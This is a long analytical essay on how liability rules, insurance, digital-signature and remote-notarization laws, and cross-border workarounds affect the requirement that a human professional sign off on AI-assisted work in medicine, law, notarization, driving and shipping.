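Both arguments leave a doctor responsible for spotting the AI's mistakes. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that doctors are poorly prepared for this. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), one pneumonia detector that Price discusses worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise features of the hospital's surroundings instead of the disease. A doctor could hardly discover that from one patient's X-ray, but someone comparing results across hospitals could.

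A shortage of specialists is another problem. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work could help a town that has no ophthalmologist, but if an ophthalmologist must check every result, Price told Michigan Law, "you just lost the value of the tool".

In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians limited, clearly defined jobs and the training to do them. In the long term, Price wants regulators to test some systems as independent tools for places with little medical expertise, and experts to audit random samples of the systems' work. The remedy that Froomkin and colleagues propose would rule out these independent systems, because it requires a doctor to review every diagnosis.

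Price has the stronger case on patients' access to care. Doctors also can't do a "meaningful" review without enough time and information. But random audits would not replace a doctor who refuses to sign off in a particular case, and a patient the AI misdiagnosed between audits would still need someone to sue.

### What courts have decided

Courts have decided very few cases that could test these arguments. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava, an executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics that there was no documented American malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. According to Stanford University's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha had to include conventional software in their analysis of more than 800 injury cases because AI seldom appeared in legal decisions. The law firm Hogan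 Lovells finds little case law on how to divide liability among doctors, hospitals and developers.

One of the closest cases involves heart-screening software in Alabama. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic in 2015 because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Staff ran tests and sent the results to HeartWise, a company whose software marked each one normal or abnormal. FindLaw's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* records testimony that a nurse practitioner then essentially gave Sampson a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of a congenital heart condition.

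His widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and the software company, HeartWise. HeartWise argued that only the clinic and the doctors owed the duty she claimed. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the company escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The software applied a medical researcher's protocols, so the case is weak evidence of how courts will treat an AI that reaches its own diagnosis. But it gives developers a reason to keep a doctor in the process, because the doctor's authority over the decision can protect the developer from liability.

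That protection may be weaker when a chatbot advises patients directly. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, a man is suing OpenAI over its health chatbot under product liability law and other theories, and is trying to hold executives personally liable. The court has consolidated the suit with other ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*.

Hospitals and developers are also negotiating over who will bear the risk. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes "a standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over AI agents, which can act with less supervision. He says healthcare providers are still liable in most states (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

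In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) called for laws that would protect physicians when AI they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance, and hospitals and insurers to be held responsible for harmful errors when they require doctors to use a particular product. The AMA's framework also targets indemnification clauses in contracts, which can make a customer cover a vendor's losses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

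These changes would be fairer to a physician who had no way to detect the error. They could also weaken physicians' position. A developer that already pays for its AI's mistakes, and has insurance for them, benefits less from having a physician approve each result, so it would have more reason to ask legislators to let the AI work alone.

### Moving responsibility to a company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can qualify as self-driving only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or running a red light while the system is driving. They must still take over when the car properly signals them to, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

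The Act also allows journeys with no user-in-charge, in which a licensed company oversees the vehicle. Regulators can fine a responsible company or withdraw its authorisation, and withholding important safety information can be a crime. The government has said it plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

Compensation is handled separately, under an Act of 2018. The insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims therefore don't have to prove that a driver was careless. Together, the two Acts provide someone to pay the victim and someone for regulators to punish, and neither has to be a human driver.

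This would have changed the position of someone like Uber's safety driver, who faced prosecution for failing to correct the software. But it also makes the driver less important. A user-in-charge is safer from blame because the law no longer requires them to drive, and some journeys don't legally require a user-in-charge at all.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to claim against the makers of AI. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it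 is likely.

The maker cannot use a contract to exclude this liability to the injured person, and the liability does not shrink because someone else, such as a doctor, also contributed to the harm. A doctor's approval of the output therefore gives an AI company less protection than HeartWise got from its licence, though the company could still try to recover part of the cost from the doctor. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a lawsuit because of an AI's bad legal advice would need another basis for a claim, such as a lawyer's negligence.

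California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, so a company there can't name the AI as the responsible party.

These American laws keep responsibility with people and organisations, but they do not preserve anyone's job. A company is a legal person, so it can own the AI, answer for its mistakes and buy insurance without employing a professional to approve each decision. Only a separate rule, such as the one that reserves prescribing for licence holders, makes a professional's approval necessary.

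### What insurers will cover

A company that wants to accept liability for an AI's work needs enough money to pay claims or an insurer willing to pay them. Some insurers have become less willing to cover AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for other business policies, including professional liability.

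Insurers have reason to be cautious because AI mistakes can come all at once. If 1,000 doctors each make an occasional error, the claims arrive fairly steadily. A faulty update to a model that serves the same patients could cause thousands of similar errors in a week, and an insurer that covered many of the model's users would have to pay all of their claims.

An insurance exclusion for AI errors can protect the professional's role if a company can insure a physician who uses AI but can't insure the AI alone. The protection disappears if the exclusion also applies to the physician's own policy. Similarly, a lawyer without cover for AI errors would take a much bigger personal risk by signing AI-drafted work, and might refuse to use AI or demand a higher fee.

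Other insurers are selling cover for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered policies on AI performance since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, introduced cover from underwriters at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI prescription renewals in Utah. Insurers can price such policies more confidently as they collect records of how often a system fails. Human review may produce those records and so make it possible to insure the system without a human reviewer.

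### When a reviewer is cheaper than insurance

Suppose, as before, that a company handles a million prescription renewals a year, a physician's one-minute review costs $2.47, and the physician catches half of the AI's mistakes. Suppose also that one in 100 of the remaining mistakes leads to a claim, and that an insurer charges premiums 50 per cent above the claims it expects to pay. The figures are invented, apart from the physician's pay.

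| | AI makes one mistake in 500 | AI makes one mistake in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a year without review | 20 | 2 |
| Claims a year with review | 10 | 1 |
| Annual cost of review | $2.47 million | $2.47 million |
| Average claim at which review pays for itself | About $165,000 | About $1.65 million |

With the weaker AI, review prevents ten claims a year. If the average claim costs $300,000, this saves $4.5 million in premiums, so the company has a financial reason to keep its physicians even if the law doesn't require them. With the better AI, review prevents only one claim a year and saves $450,000, so the company would save about $2 million a year by dropping the physicians and paying the higher premium.

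Insurers could delay a company's decision to remove the human reviewer by refusing to cover unreviewed renewals or charging much more for them. Large punitive damages would have a similar effect if juries awarded them more often against companies that had removed the reviewer. A cap on damages would make removal cheaper, and so would a second AI that reliably caught the same mistakes.

The calculation leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. If most people with a legitimate complaint don't bring a claim, the company's premiums will understate what the physicians' review is worth. Legislators may then have good reason to require the review even though the company would save money without it.

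Liability therefore protects a signer's role only while no cheaper party can legally take on the risk and insure it. If a sign-off rule still requires a physician, the company in the second column must keep paying for one, but it would gain about $2 million a year if the rule were waived or repealed. It can also point legislators to a company that will answer for the mistakes and an insurer that will pay for them, which removes one of the profession's better arguments for keeping the rule.

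## What happened when signatures and notarization went digital?

Over the past 25 years, legislators have had to decide what to do about required human acts that technology had made awkward. A legal formality is a requirement, such as writing, a signature, a witness or notarization, without which an act has no legal effect. Most formalities were designed for a person with pen and paper. Legislators kept the signature for ordinary business contracts but stopped requiring any person to know about the deal. They still required a human notary for notarization, but allowed the notary to work by video.

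### What formalities are for

The standard account of what legal formalities do comes from "Consideration and Form", a 1941 article by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. It gives formalities three functions. They provide proof of what people agreed, in case of a dispute. They encourage caution, because having to sign a document or visit a notary makes people think before they commit. They also mark an act as legally binding, so that a judge can tell a contract from a casual remark. CALI's *Bargain or Gift?*, a chapter of an online casebook, counts deterring rash promises as a fourth function, but Fuller treated it as part of caution.

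Notarizing a house sale serves all three purposes. The notary's certificate is evidence that the owner signed, the appointment gives the owner time to reconsider, and the seal distinguishes the final deed from a draft.

The functions can also conflict. A one-click online purchase, for example, leaves an excellent record but gives the buyer almost no time to reconsider. Kennedy (2024), in *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, argues that Fuller underplayed conflict among the considerations he identified.

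### Contracts that no human has read

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law for American states. It gives electronic records and signatures the same standing as paper ones if both sides have agreed to deal electronically. It was meant to remove obstacles such as the more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled cheques. Every state except New York has adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's article *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

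Section 14 allows software agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges shipment. Both companies are bound, although no employee on either side has seen the order. The drafters reasoned that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine. They expected that AI might one day let software act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the Act accordingly.

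The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 protects contracts that software forms, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

Both acts leave out wills. The state act's drafters thought this made little practical difference, because the act covers dealings between two or more people and a will usually involves only one. Wills also need reliable formalities more than most documents do, since nobody can ask the author what they meant after they die. A 2019 model law allows electronic wills, and a minority of states have adopted it. The E-Sign Act also excludes adoption and divorce, court documents, and some important notices, such as those for eviction or the loss of health insurance.

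The state act offers some protection against haste. A person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's software can cancel the transaction if the software provided no way to prevent or correct the mistake. They must report the mistake promptly and return what they received without having benefited from it. Companies can avoid such cancellations by adding a confirmation screen, but they cannot waive the rule by contract. Software therefore took over part of the cautionary function more than two decades ago, though many people click through the screen without reading it.

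The European Union's eIDAS regulation of 2014 gives the most secure type of electronic signature the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Only a human can make such a signature. A company can use an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it. Software can apply the seal automatically. Under a 2024 amendment, member states must also offer a digital identity wallet, a phone app for proving identity and signing documents. Germany expects to introduce its wallet in January 2027. The regulation leaves national rules on form in place, so the wallet does not replace a notary where national law requires one.

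The United Nations trade law body, UNCITRAL, adopted a model law on automated contracting in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under the model law, a court may not reject a contract solely because no human reviewed it (UNCITRAL, 2024). The software's actions are attributed to whoever uses it, even if the result was unexpected. If a company's purchasing software orders 10,000 pumps instead of 100, the company is normally bound by the order. An optional clause would stop the supplier from relying on the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier should have realised that.

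These laws removed human review from a task that was never restricted to a profession. Any adult could sign a purchase order, so no licence holders lost a monopoly when computers began to do it. None of the laws lets software perform an act reserved for a licensed profession, such as issuing a prescription.

### Notarization by video

An American notary mainly checks who is signing a document and whether they are doing so willingly. The 1999 act let notaries sign electronically, but its drafters still expected the notary to be in the same room as the signer. Remote online notarization drops that requirement, and usually works as follows:

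1. The signer submits an identity document, which software checks for signs of forgery. The signer often also answers questions drawn from their credit history or public records.
2. The notary and the signer meet on a video call. The notary compares the signer's face with the document, asks whether they understand what they are signing, and watches them sign on screen.
3. The notary adds an electronic signature and seal, which reveal any later change to the file.
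4. The notary or the company running the service stores a recording of the call.

In 2011, Virginia passed the first law allowing notarization by video. The notary had to be in Virginia, but the signer could be anywhere. Because states generally recognise notarizations that were lawful where the notary performed them, someone in a state that still required personal appearance could often use a Virginia notary instead. Companies built national services on this basis. A state that barred its own notaries from working by video therefore could not reliably prevent its residents from using remote notaries elsewhere.

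By early 2020, roughly twenty states had passed laws allowing notarization by video. During the pandemic, many governors temporarily allowed it by emergency order, and legislatures later made the change permanent. More than 40 states now have such laws, although California's may not take full effect until 2030.

A bill in Congress, the SECURE Notarization Act, would allow remote notarization nationwide and require states to recognise each other's remote notarizations. Notaries would have to know the signer personally or confirm the signer's identity with evidence such as two distinct methods of verification, according to PolicyRisk's *SECURE Notarization Act of 2025*. States would have to require that recordings be kept for at least five years, and people could still ask a court to undo a document because of fraud or forgery. Senator Warner is one of the bill's sponsors, and trade associations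 for title insurers and mortgage lenders endorsed it in a release from his office (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). But The Lobby News' *SECURE Notarization Act of 2025* (2025) shows the House version still in committee, and neither chamber appears to have passed the bill.

There is little good evidence on whether video notarization has increased fraud. A remote notary can't physically examine the signer's ID, and a criminal with a convincing fake video could approach notaries all over the country. But in-person notarization was not especially safe. In the foreclosure scandal, notaries often stamped affidavits without seeing anyone sign, and a required recording would have made that much easier to detect.

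Legislators worry about property fraud even when documents are notarized without video. An Arizona bill would have required county officials to check a notary's status before recording a quitclaim deed, which transfers whatever rights the signer has in a property without promising that they own it. According to PRIA's *2026 Bill Tracking Report* (2026), the state Senate passed the bill in February 2026, and a House committee then backed an amendment replacing its whole text. The proposal covered any notary the state appeared to have commissioned, so it addressed weaknesses in notarization generally.

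### Many notaries and few

German notaries do much more than their American counterparts, and there are far fewer of them. The figures below are approximate.

| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Number of notaries | More than 4 million | Fewer than 7,000 |
| Residents per notary | About 80 | More than 12,000 |
| Qualification | A short course or exam in some states, neither in others | Full legal training and a state appointment |
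| Main work | Check identity and witness the signature | Also advise all sides, draft the document and read it aloud |
| Fees | Often capped by the state, for example at $15 a signature in California | Set by law, and usually higher for more valuable deals |

The law requires a human in both countries, but an American notary has almost no bargaining power. If one refuses to act or asks for more money, the customer can find another at a bank or a parcel shop, or choose from thousands more by video. Virginia also caps the fee for an electronic notarization at $25, so a notary who did four an hour would bring in at most $100 an hour before the company running the service took its share.

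German notaries are scarce because state authorities appoint only as many as they think the public needs. This scarcity gives the profession well-paid work and a strong position when legislators decide how to digitize that work. A notary still can't hold out for more money on a particular deal, because the fee is fixed and the notary may not refuse work without good reason.

That position became important when an EU directive required member states to offer online company formation. According to *Electronic Filings in EU Company Law and the 28th Regime Option* (Kononov, 2025), countries implemented it unevenly and often restrictively. Germany has let founders of a GmbH, its usual form of private limited company, appear before a notary by video since August 2022. The notary must use the video system run by the profession's national chamber, the Bundesnotarkammer (2022), and founders prove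 their identity electronically, for instance with the chip in a German identity card.

German courts have also kept foreign competitors out. A company's managing director had an Austrian notary certify an electronic signature by video. In *II ZB 13/24*, Germany's highest civil court found that this did not meet German requirements, noting that the Austrian notary had not used the German chamber's system. Austria's law therefore put much less pressure on Germany than Virginia's put on other American states, which generally accept video notarizations from Virginia.

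Online company formation seems to have taken little work away from German notaries. At a parliamentary hearing recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 36. Sitzung* (2026), notaries said the system worked well but fewer people used it than they had hoped. Many Germans have no PIN for their identity card, and the government suspended a free service for resetting it in December 2023. The *Stellungnahme des Deutschen Notarvereins e.V* (2026), a statement from the association of full-time notaries, says that founders also often want to meet in person, especially in rural areas. These are the profession's own impressions rather than a count of how founders chose.

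Bundesnotarkammer's *Gründungsprozesse modernisieren und beschleunigen* (2026) attributes delays in starting a company mainly to steps after the notary's part, such as waiting up to six months for a tax number. It proposes that notaries send founders' data directly to tax offices and banks, which could also reuse the notary's identity check. Under this proposal, going digital would make notaries more central to the process.

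### The dispute over share transfers

A German bill, planned to take effect in October 2026, would extend video notarization to the formation of stock corporations and to more powers of attorney. It leaves out the transfer of shares in a GmbH, which would still require an in-person meeting. Notaries defend this exclusion because buyers and sellers have opposing interests. They argue that weaker parties speak up less on video, and that hesitation and pressure are harder for a notary to see.

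Businesses want the exclusion removed. *Beurkundungspflichten modernisieren, Startup-Finanzierung vereinfachen* (2026), a position paper from the technology industry association Bitkom, says that notarization adds cost and delay when start-ups need money quickly. Sebastian Omlor, a law professor who broadly supports the notaries, agrees with businesses on this point. In written evidence published by the Bundestag (2026), he argues that the parties to a funding round or a reorganisation within one group have often already agreed, so the notary mainly provides identification and proof, both of which can be done reliably by video.

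Omlor's distinction is more convincing than a blanket rule, because a first-time founder selling shares to an experienced investor may need a neutral adviser physically present, while two subsidiaries of the same company do not. But three of the six experts at the hearing were notaries, and even the one who wanted the bill to go further did not propose removing notaries from the process.

The more serious threat is the European Commission's March 2026 proposal for a new type of company, the EU Inc. Founders could register one online within 48 hours for less than €100, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brussels targets faster company creation aiming to boost competitiveness* (2026). They would not need a notary to form the company or transfer its shares. The proposal relies more on automated checks and on controls after registration, which Omlor thinks would increase the risk of identity fraud.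 Europe's notaries call the proposal unfair competition that would start "a race to the bottom", according to Agence Europe's *Council of Notariats of EU concerned about proposed 28th regime for companies* (2026).

The Commission wants the European Parliament and national governments to agree on the proposal by the end of 2026. If they do, German founders will have an alternative to the country's notary rule even if Germany never repeals it. Dörte Zimmermann, a Berlin notary, told the hearing that the pressure had come from the market and that Germany had perhaps been too slow to respond. Notaries had enough influence over German law to keep their place in the online process, but they have much less control over a law that 27 countries negotiate.

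### Which functions still need a person?

Of the purposes that signatures and notarization serve, proof survived digitization best. An electronic seal reveals changes that a reader of a paper contract could miss, and a recording of the signing preserves more detail than a notary's memory does. Software can also do most of the work of identifying signers. As fake video improves, a cryptographic check of an identity card's chip may become more reliable than a notary's judgement of a face on a screen, though it can't detect the use of a stolen card and PIN.

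Marking an act as binding is even easier. A person can do it by clicking a clearly labelled button, and software agents can do it between themselves by following an agreed protocol. In 1999, Section 14 removed the need for a person to do this.

Digital contracting has done less to preserve caution. When software agents make a contract, nobody is present to have second thoughts, so a person can be cautious only beforehand, when setting the agent's limits. If a manager authorises an agent to make purchases of up to $10,000 each, that one decision may cover thousands of contracts, much as one physician's protocol can cover thousands of refills.

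AI could restore some of this caution by explaining a contract in plain language, asking questions to test whether the signer understands it, and imposing a day's delay if the answers are poor. It might do this more patiently than a busy notary. But a seller would have an interest in its AI closing the deal, whereas a German notary must be neutral and protect inexperienced parties. Legislators could require the AI to be independent too. German notaries would then have to show that they notice pressure or confusion that the AI misses, and their own argument against video suggests that they would have to meet the parties in person to do so.

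## Can a national sign-off rule be avoided from abroad?

The EU Inc. would give German founders a way around the notary, and other national sign-off rules can be avoided in similar ways. A company can have the work done abroad and signed at home, or put the supervising person in another country. Customers can use a foreign service, and shipowners can register their ships in a country whose rules suit them. Some of these routes still require a local signature, so the signer loses most of the work but keeps a veto, while on others the signer loses the veto too.

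### Work done abroad and signed at home

American hospitals were sending scans overseas long before AI could read them. A scan taken at night in Ohio reaches a radiologist in India or Australia during the working day. Risk Rx, a newsletter on medical risk, calls this arrangement a "nighthawk" service. The overseas radiologist sends back a preliminary reading, and an American radiologist then reads the scan and issues the final report.

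That second reading can turn into a formality. The Radiology Group, an Atlanta company, had contractors in India draft reports for American hospitals. The contractors were not allowed to practise medicine in the United States, so its American radiologists were supposed to study the images, correct the drafts and sign them. Federal prosecutors alleged that one radiologist signed more than 100,000 reports and often approved drafts for CT scans in under 30 seconds, according to *U.S. Attorney Announces $3.1 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Radiology Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. In the settlement, which a judge approved in March 2024, the company and its chief executive admitted that this radiologist had repeatedly approved reports without looking at the relevant images.

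One person could have signed all 100,000 reports in about half a working year at 30 seconds each, but would have needed nearly ten years at ten minutes each. The case also depended on a whistleblower being willing to report the practice, because the government joined a lawsuit the whistleblower had already filed.

Prosecutors could treat this as fraud because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, does not pay for any part of a medical service that a provider subcontracts abroad. *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, gives the example of a radiologist in India. The law firm Reed Smith advises in *$3.1M FCA settlement underscores why official final radiology interpretation reports* that the radiologist who signs must always read the images independently and prepare their own report. If radiologists follow that advice,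 an overseas draft saves them little time, so companies have a strong incentive to cut the second reading short.

These rules protect American radiologists more from foreign competitors than from software. A hospital could use drafts from an AI model running on an American server without breaking the rule on location, though the requirement for a real reading would still apply. Signify Research, a market research firm, sees the Radiology Group case as a warning for companies that sell AI-drafted reports.

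Engineering drawings can be sent across borders just as easily. A Florida engineer can still refuse to seal drawings from an overseas office, but most of the hours are worked abroad.

### Supervisors in another country

Remote assistants advise Waymo's driverless taxis when the software can't work out a situation on the road. In February 2026 about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that two of the company's four centres are in the Philippines and the others are in Arizona and Michigan. The assistants can't steer the cars. Only a team in the United States that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car.

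US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven developers of driverless vehicles about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), found that only Waymo used assistants overseas. They made up half of its remote workforce and needed a local driving licence but not an American one. Messages between the cars and the overseas assistants took an average of 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene, so it is hard to tell how much the vehicles depend on them.

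The companies also said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American licence or was looking at outdated images. The incident shows that assistants can affect safety, but it doesn't show that distance caused the mistake.

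Lawmakers have responded mainly by trying to move the assistants' jobs to the United States. In May 2026 a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would require remote drivers, remote assistants and dispatchers for driverless trucks to be "physically located within the United States" or its territories, as quoted in Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). Remote and backup drivers would also need a commercial licence, and time spent monitoring a truck would count towards their legal limit on driving hours, according to Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*. An advisory committee would recommend how many vehicles one person may be responsible for.

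The bill covers commercial vehicles, so it would not apply to Waymo's robotaxis. Markey has promised separate legislation on where remote assistants work and what qualifications they need (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). One truck developer, Bot Auto, has already committed voluntarily to using remote assistants based in the U.S. (FreightWaves, *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*).

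A location rule would bring back few jobs. If half of Waymo's 70 posts are overseas, moving them would create 35 posts in the United States. Staffing those around the clock would take roughly 150 people working 40 hours a week, for a fleet that gives more than 400,000 rides a week. A limit on vehicles per assistant could create many more jobs. In Washington, DC, a bill revised in November 2026 would let the city set such a limit, cap assistants' hours and require them to hold a driving licence, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026). If the city required one assistant for every ten vehicles, a fleet of 3,000 would need 300 assistants on duty.

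### Customers who go to the service

Los Algodones, a small Mexican town near Yuma, Arizona, has several hundred dentists who mostly treat Americans and Canadians. The patients cross the border for lower prices, and the dentists need only Mexican licences. An American licensing board has no authority over treatment in Mexico and can't realistically stop patients from travelling there.

Travel takes time and money, so it mainly suits expensive treatment that a patient can plan. But someone can ask a foreign AI system about a rash or a lease without leaving home, or download an openly published model and run it on their own computer. In the second case, a licensing board may have no company to pursue. Even if New York's bill on chatbot advice became law, it would be difficult to collect damages from an operator with no American staff or assets.

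This route bypasses the professional completely, as long as the customer only wants information. A patient whose chatbot recommends an antibiotic still needs a prescription from someone the pharmacist will accept.

### Ships that choose their regulator

A ship must follow the law of the country whose flag it flies, and the owner largely chooses that country. American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, partly to hire cheaper foreign crews. Today Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by carrying capacity, although most of those ships have owners elsewhere. Critics call such registers flags of convenience. The UN's law of the sea convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but countries have never agreed on an effective way to enforce this.

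The flag state also decides how many people a ship needs. Under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, a large commercial ship must carry a document from its flag state listing the minimum number of officers and crew and their qualifications. An owner who finds one country's minimum too high can try to register the ship in a country with a lower one.

Owners replaced many American and European crews with lower-paid workers from countries such as the Philippines and India, but the ships still carried crews. International rules on training and safe crewing limited how far registers could loosen their requirements, and until recently no owner could run a cargo ship without people. Technology that replaces the crew removes the practical need for people on board, but not the international rules.

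In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times but does not have to be on board, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The voluntary code took effect in July 2026. The IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030 that would come into force in 2032.

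The code may preserve more jobs than its name suggests. *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) analyses an advanced draft that still required human oversight and a minimum crew on board. Friedman notes that this seems to contradict the draft's definition of an autonomous ship. If the binding version lets flag states set the minimum crew at zero, ship registers could compete to offer that. A master on shore could also work from a low-wage country, as Waymo's assistants do.

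### How countries defend their rules

A country has the most control over a ship when the ship arrives in its port. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker *Amoco Cadiz* ran aground off France and spilled its cargo of oil. Four years later, European countries agreed to coordinate inspections of visiting ships, whatever their flag, and to detain unsafe ones. A port state can also inspect an autonomous ship and detain it if it is unsafe. The draft that Friedman analyses urges coastal states to admit such ships only if satisfied that they fully comply with the code.

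Robotaxi companies also can't avoid local rules by placing their remote assistants abroad, because the cars have to use local roads. CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 and that the company then stopped freeway rides across the United States.

Services delivered over the internet are harder to stop. American states generally treat a remote consultation as taking place where the patient is, so a doctor in Manila needs a licence from the patient's state. A medical board can't easily punish someone in another country, but it can rely on local pharmacists to refuse invalid prescriptions.

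A country can also refuse to recognise foreign approvals, as Germany did when a court there rejected the Austrian notary's video certification. European Union members, however, generally have to honour prescriptions for medicines from doctors in other member states. A patient in a strict country can therefore use a prescription from a more permissive one, with exceptions for some drugs.

Payment rules are often easier to enforce than licensing, because the government only has to withhold money from a company in its jurisdiction. Besides Medicare's ban, federal guidance prohibits state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, from paying for offshore telemedicine, according to HomeCare. Two American heart-monitoring companies agreed to pay nearly $45 million over claims that involved technicians abroad, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cardiac Monitoring Companies to Pay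 More than $44.8 Million* records. In the earlier example of a million prescription renewals, the company could pay a physician living abroad $3 per signature instead of paying a local one $4. A rule like Medicare's removes that saving, but only for patients whose insurer follows it.

### What trade agreements allow

The main global treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services, which members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have followed since 1995. It covers services that cross a border, such as a scan sent to India to be read, and customers who travel, such as patients who go to Mexico for dental work. It also covers foreign companies that open local offices and professionals who go abroad to work. Each country lists the sectors it will open and any limits it wants to keep.

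The agreement lets a country require a local licence, even in a sector it has opened, if the requirement is objective and no more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality. Countries may recognise foreign qualifications but don't have to. They can also restrict trade to protect health, as long as they don't use this as an excuse for discrimination. A rule that a physician must approve every prescription is therefore fairly safe from challenge under the agreement if it applies equally to domestic and foreign companies.

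Rules that exclude people because of where they live are more vulnerable to challenge under trade agreements. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada generally bars each country from requiring suppliers from the other two to live or open an office there before selling services across the border, though each has listed exceptions. The House bill's location rule for truck assistants could raise a similar issue.

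Trade law is a slow way to challenge such a rule. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges found that the United States had promised, apparently by accident, to open its market to online betting, and that a complete ban on remote supply broke that promise. They accepted that the ban protected public morals but not that the United States applied it equally to domestic and foreign companies. Antigua and Barbuda, which had brought the case, gained little from winning because the United States moved to withdraw the promise instead of lifting the ban.

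### China and Saudi Arabia

China has some of the clearest limits on AI prescribing. Under national trial rules from 2022, the doctor who sees a patient online must personally issue the prescription, and AI may not generate it automatically (Techlife, *It Is Strictly Forbidden To Use Artificial Intelligence To Automatically Generate Prescriptions*). Zou (2025) reports in *Hunan bars use of AI to prescribe medicines* that Hunan province repeated the ban in February 2025 and required online hospitals to send prescriptions through a provincial platform that can trace them. In May 2026 the national drug regulator said that online drug platforms may not use AI to review, approve or renew prescriptions.

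Regulators presumably keep returning to the subject because online sellers break the rules. Sixth Tone's *China Tightens Online Pharmacy Rules on AI Use and Prescriptions* (2026) reports that buyers have reused old prescription codes, and a former industry official lists instant prescriptions and AI-based review among the abuses. The 2026 guidelines are not formal law, but they should make violations easier to prove. Online drug sales exceeded 80 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in 2025. China allows AI elsewhere in medicine. A framework from August 2026 requires clinical testing before software can assist doctors with diagnosis, according to the ITA Beijing Office's *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026).

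Synyi AI, a Shanghai start-up, has tested a more ambitious system in Saudi Arabia, where it opened a pilot clinic with a local hospital group in 2025. Patients describe their symptoms on a tablet to an AI called Dr Hua, and human assistants take X-rays and heart tracings. The AI then makes a diagnosis and proposes treatment for about 30 respiratory conditions. A doctor signs off on the plan but doesn't examine the patient on routine visits, according to Mathur, in *World's first AI medical clinic opens in Saudi Arabia*.

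By May 2025 only a few dozen patients had used the clinic, all free of charge. Synyi reported an error rate below 0.3 per cent in earlier testing, and planned to give the pilot's data to Saudi regulators, hoping for approval within 18 months. A physician still approved every plan, so the pilot isn't clear evidence that the company was avoiding Chinese law. But it shows how a company can build a safety record in one country and perhaps use it to ask for looser rules in another.

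In all three countries, a physician normally has to approve a prescription. China excludes AI from more of the process, while the Saudi pilot leaves the physician little to do besides approve prescriptions. The later phases of Utah's pilot would reduce the physician's role even further.

### When avoidance works

A company can avoid a sign-off rule from abroad most easily when its work can be delivered across borders, local enforcement is weak, and the customer doesn't need a local signature to get a drug, a court ruling or a building permit. The four professions differ most in whether customers need that signature.

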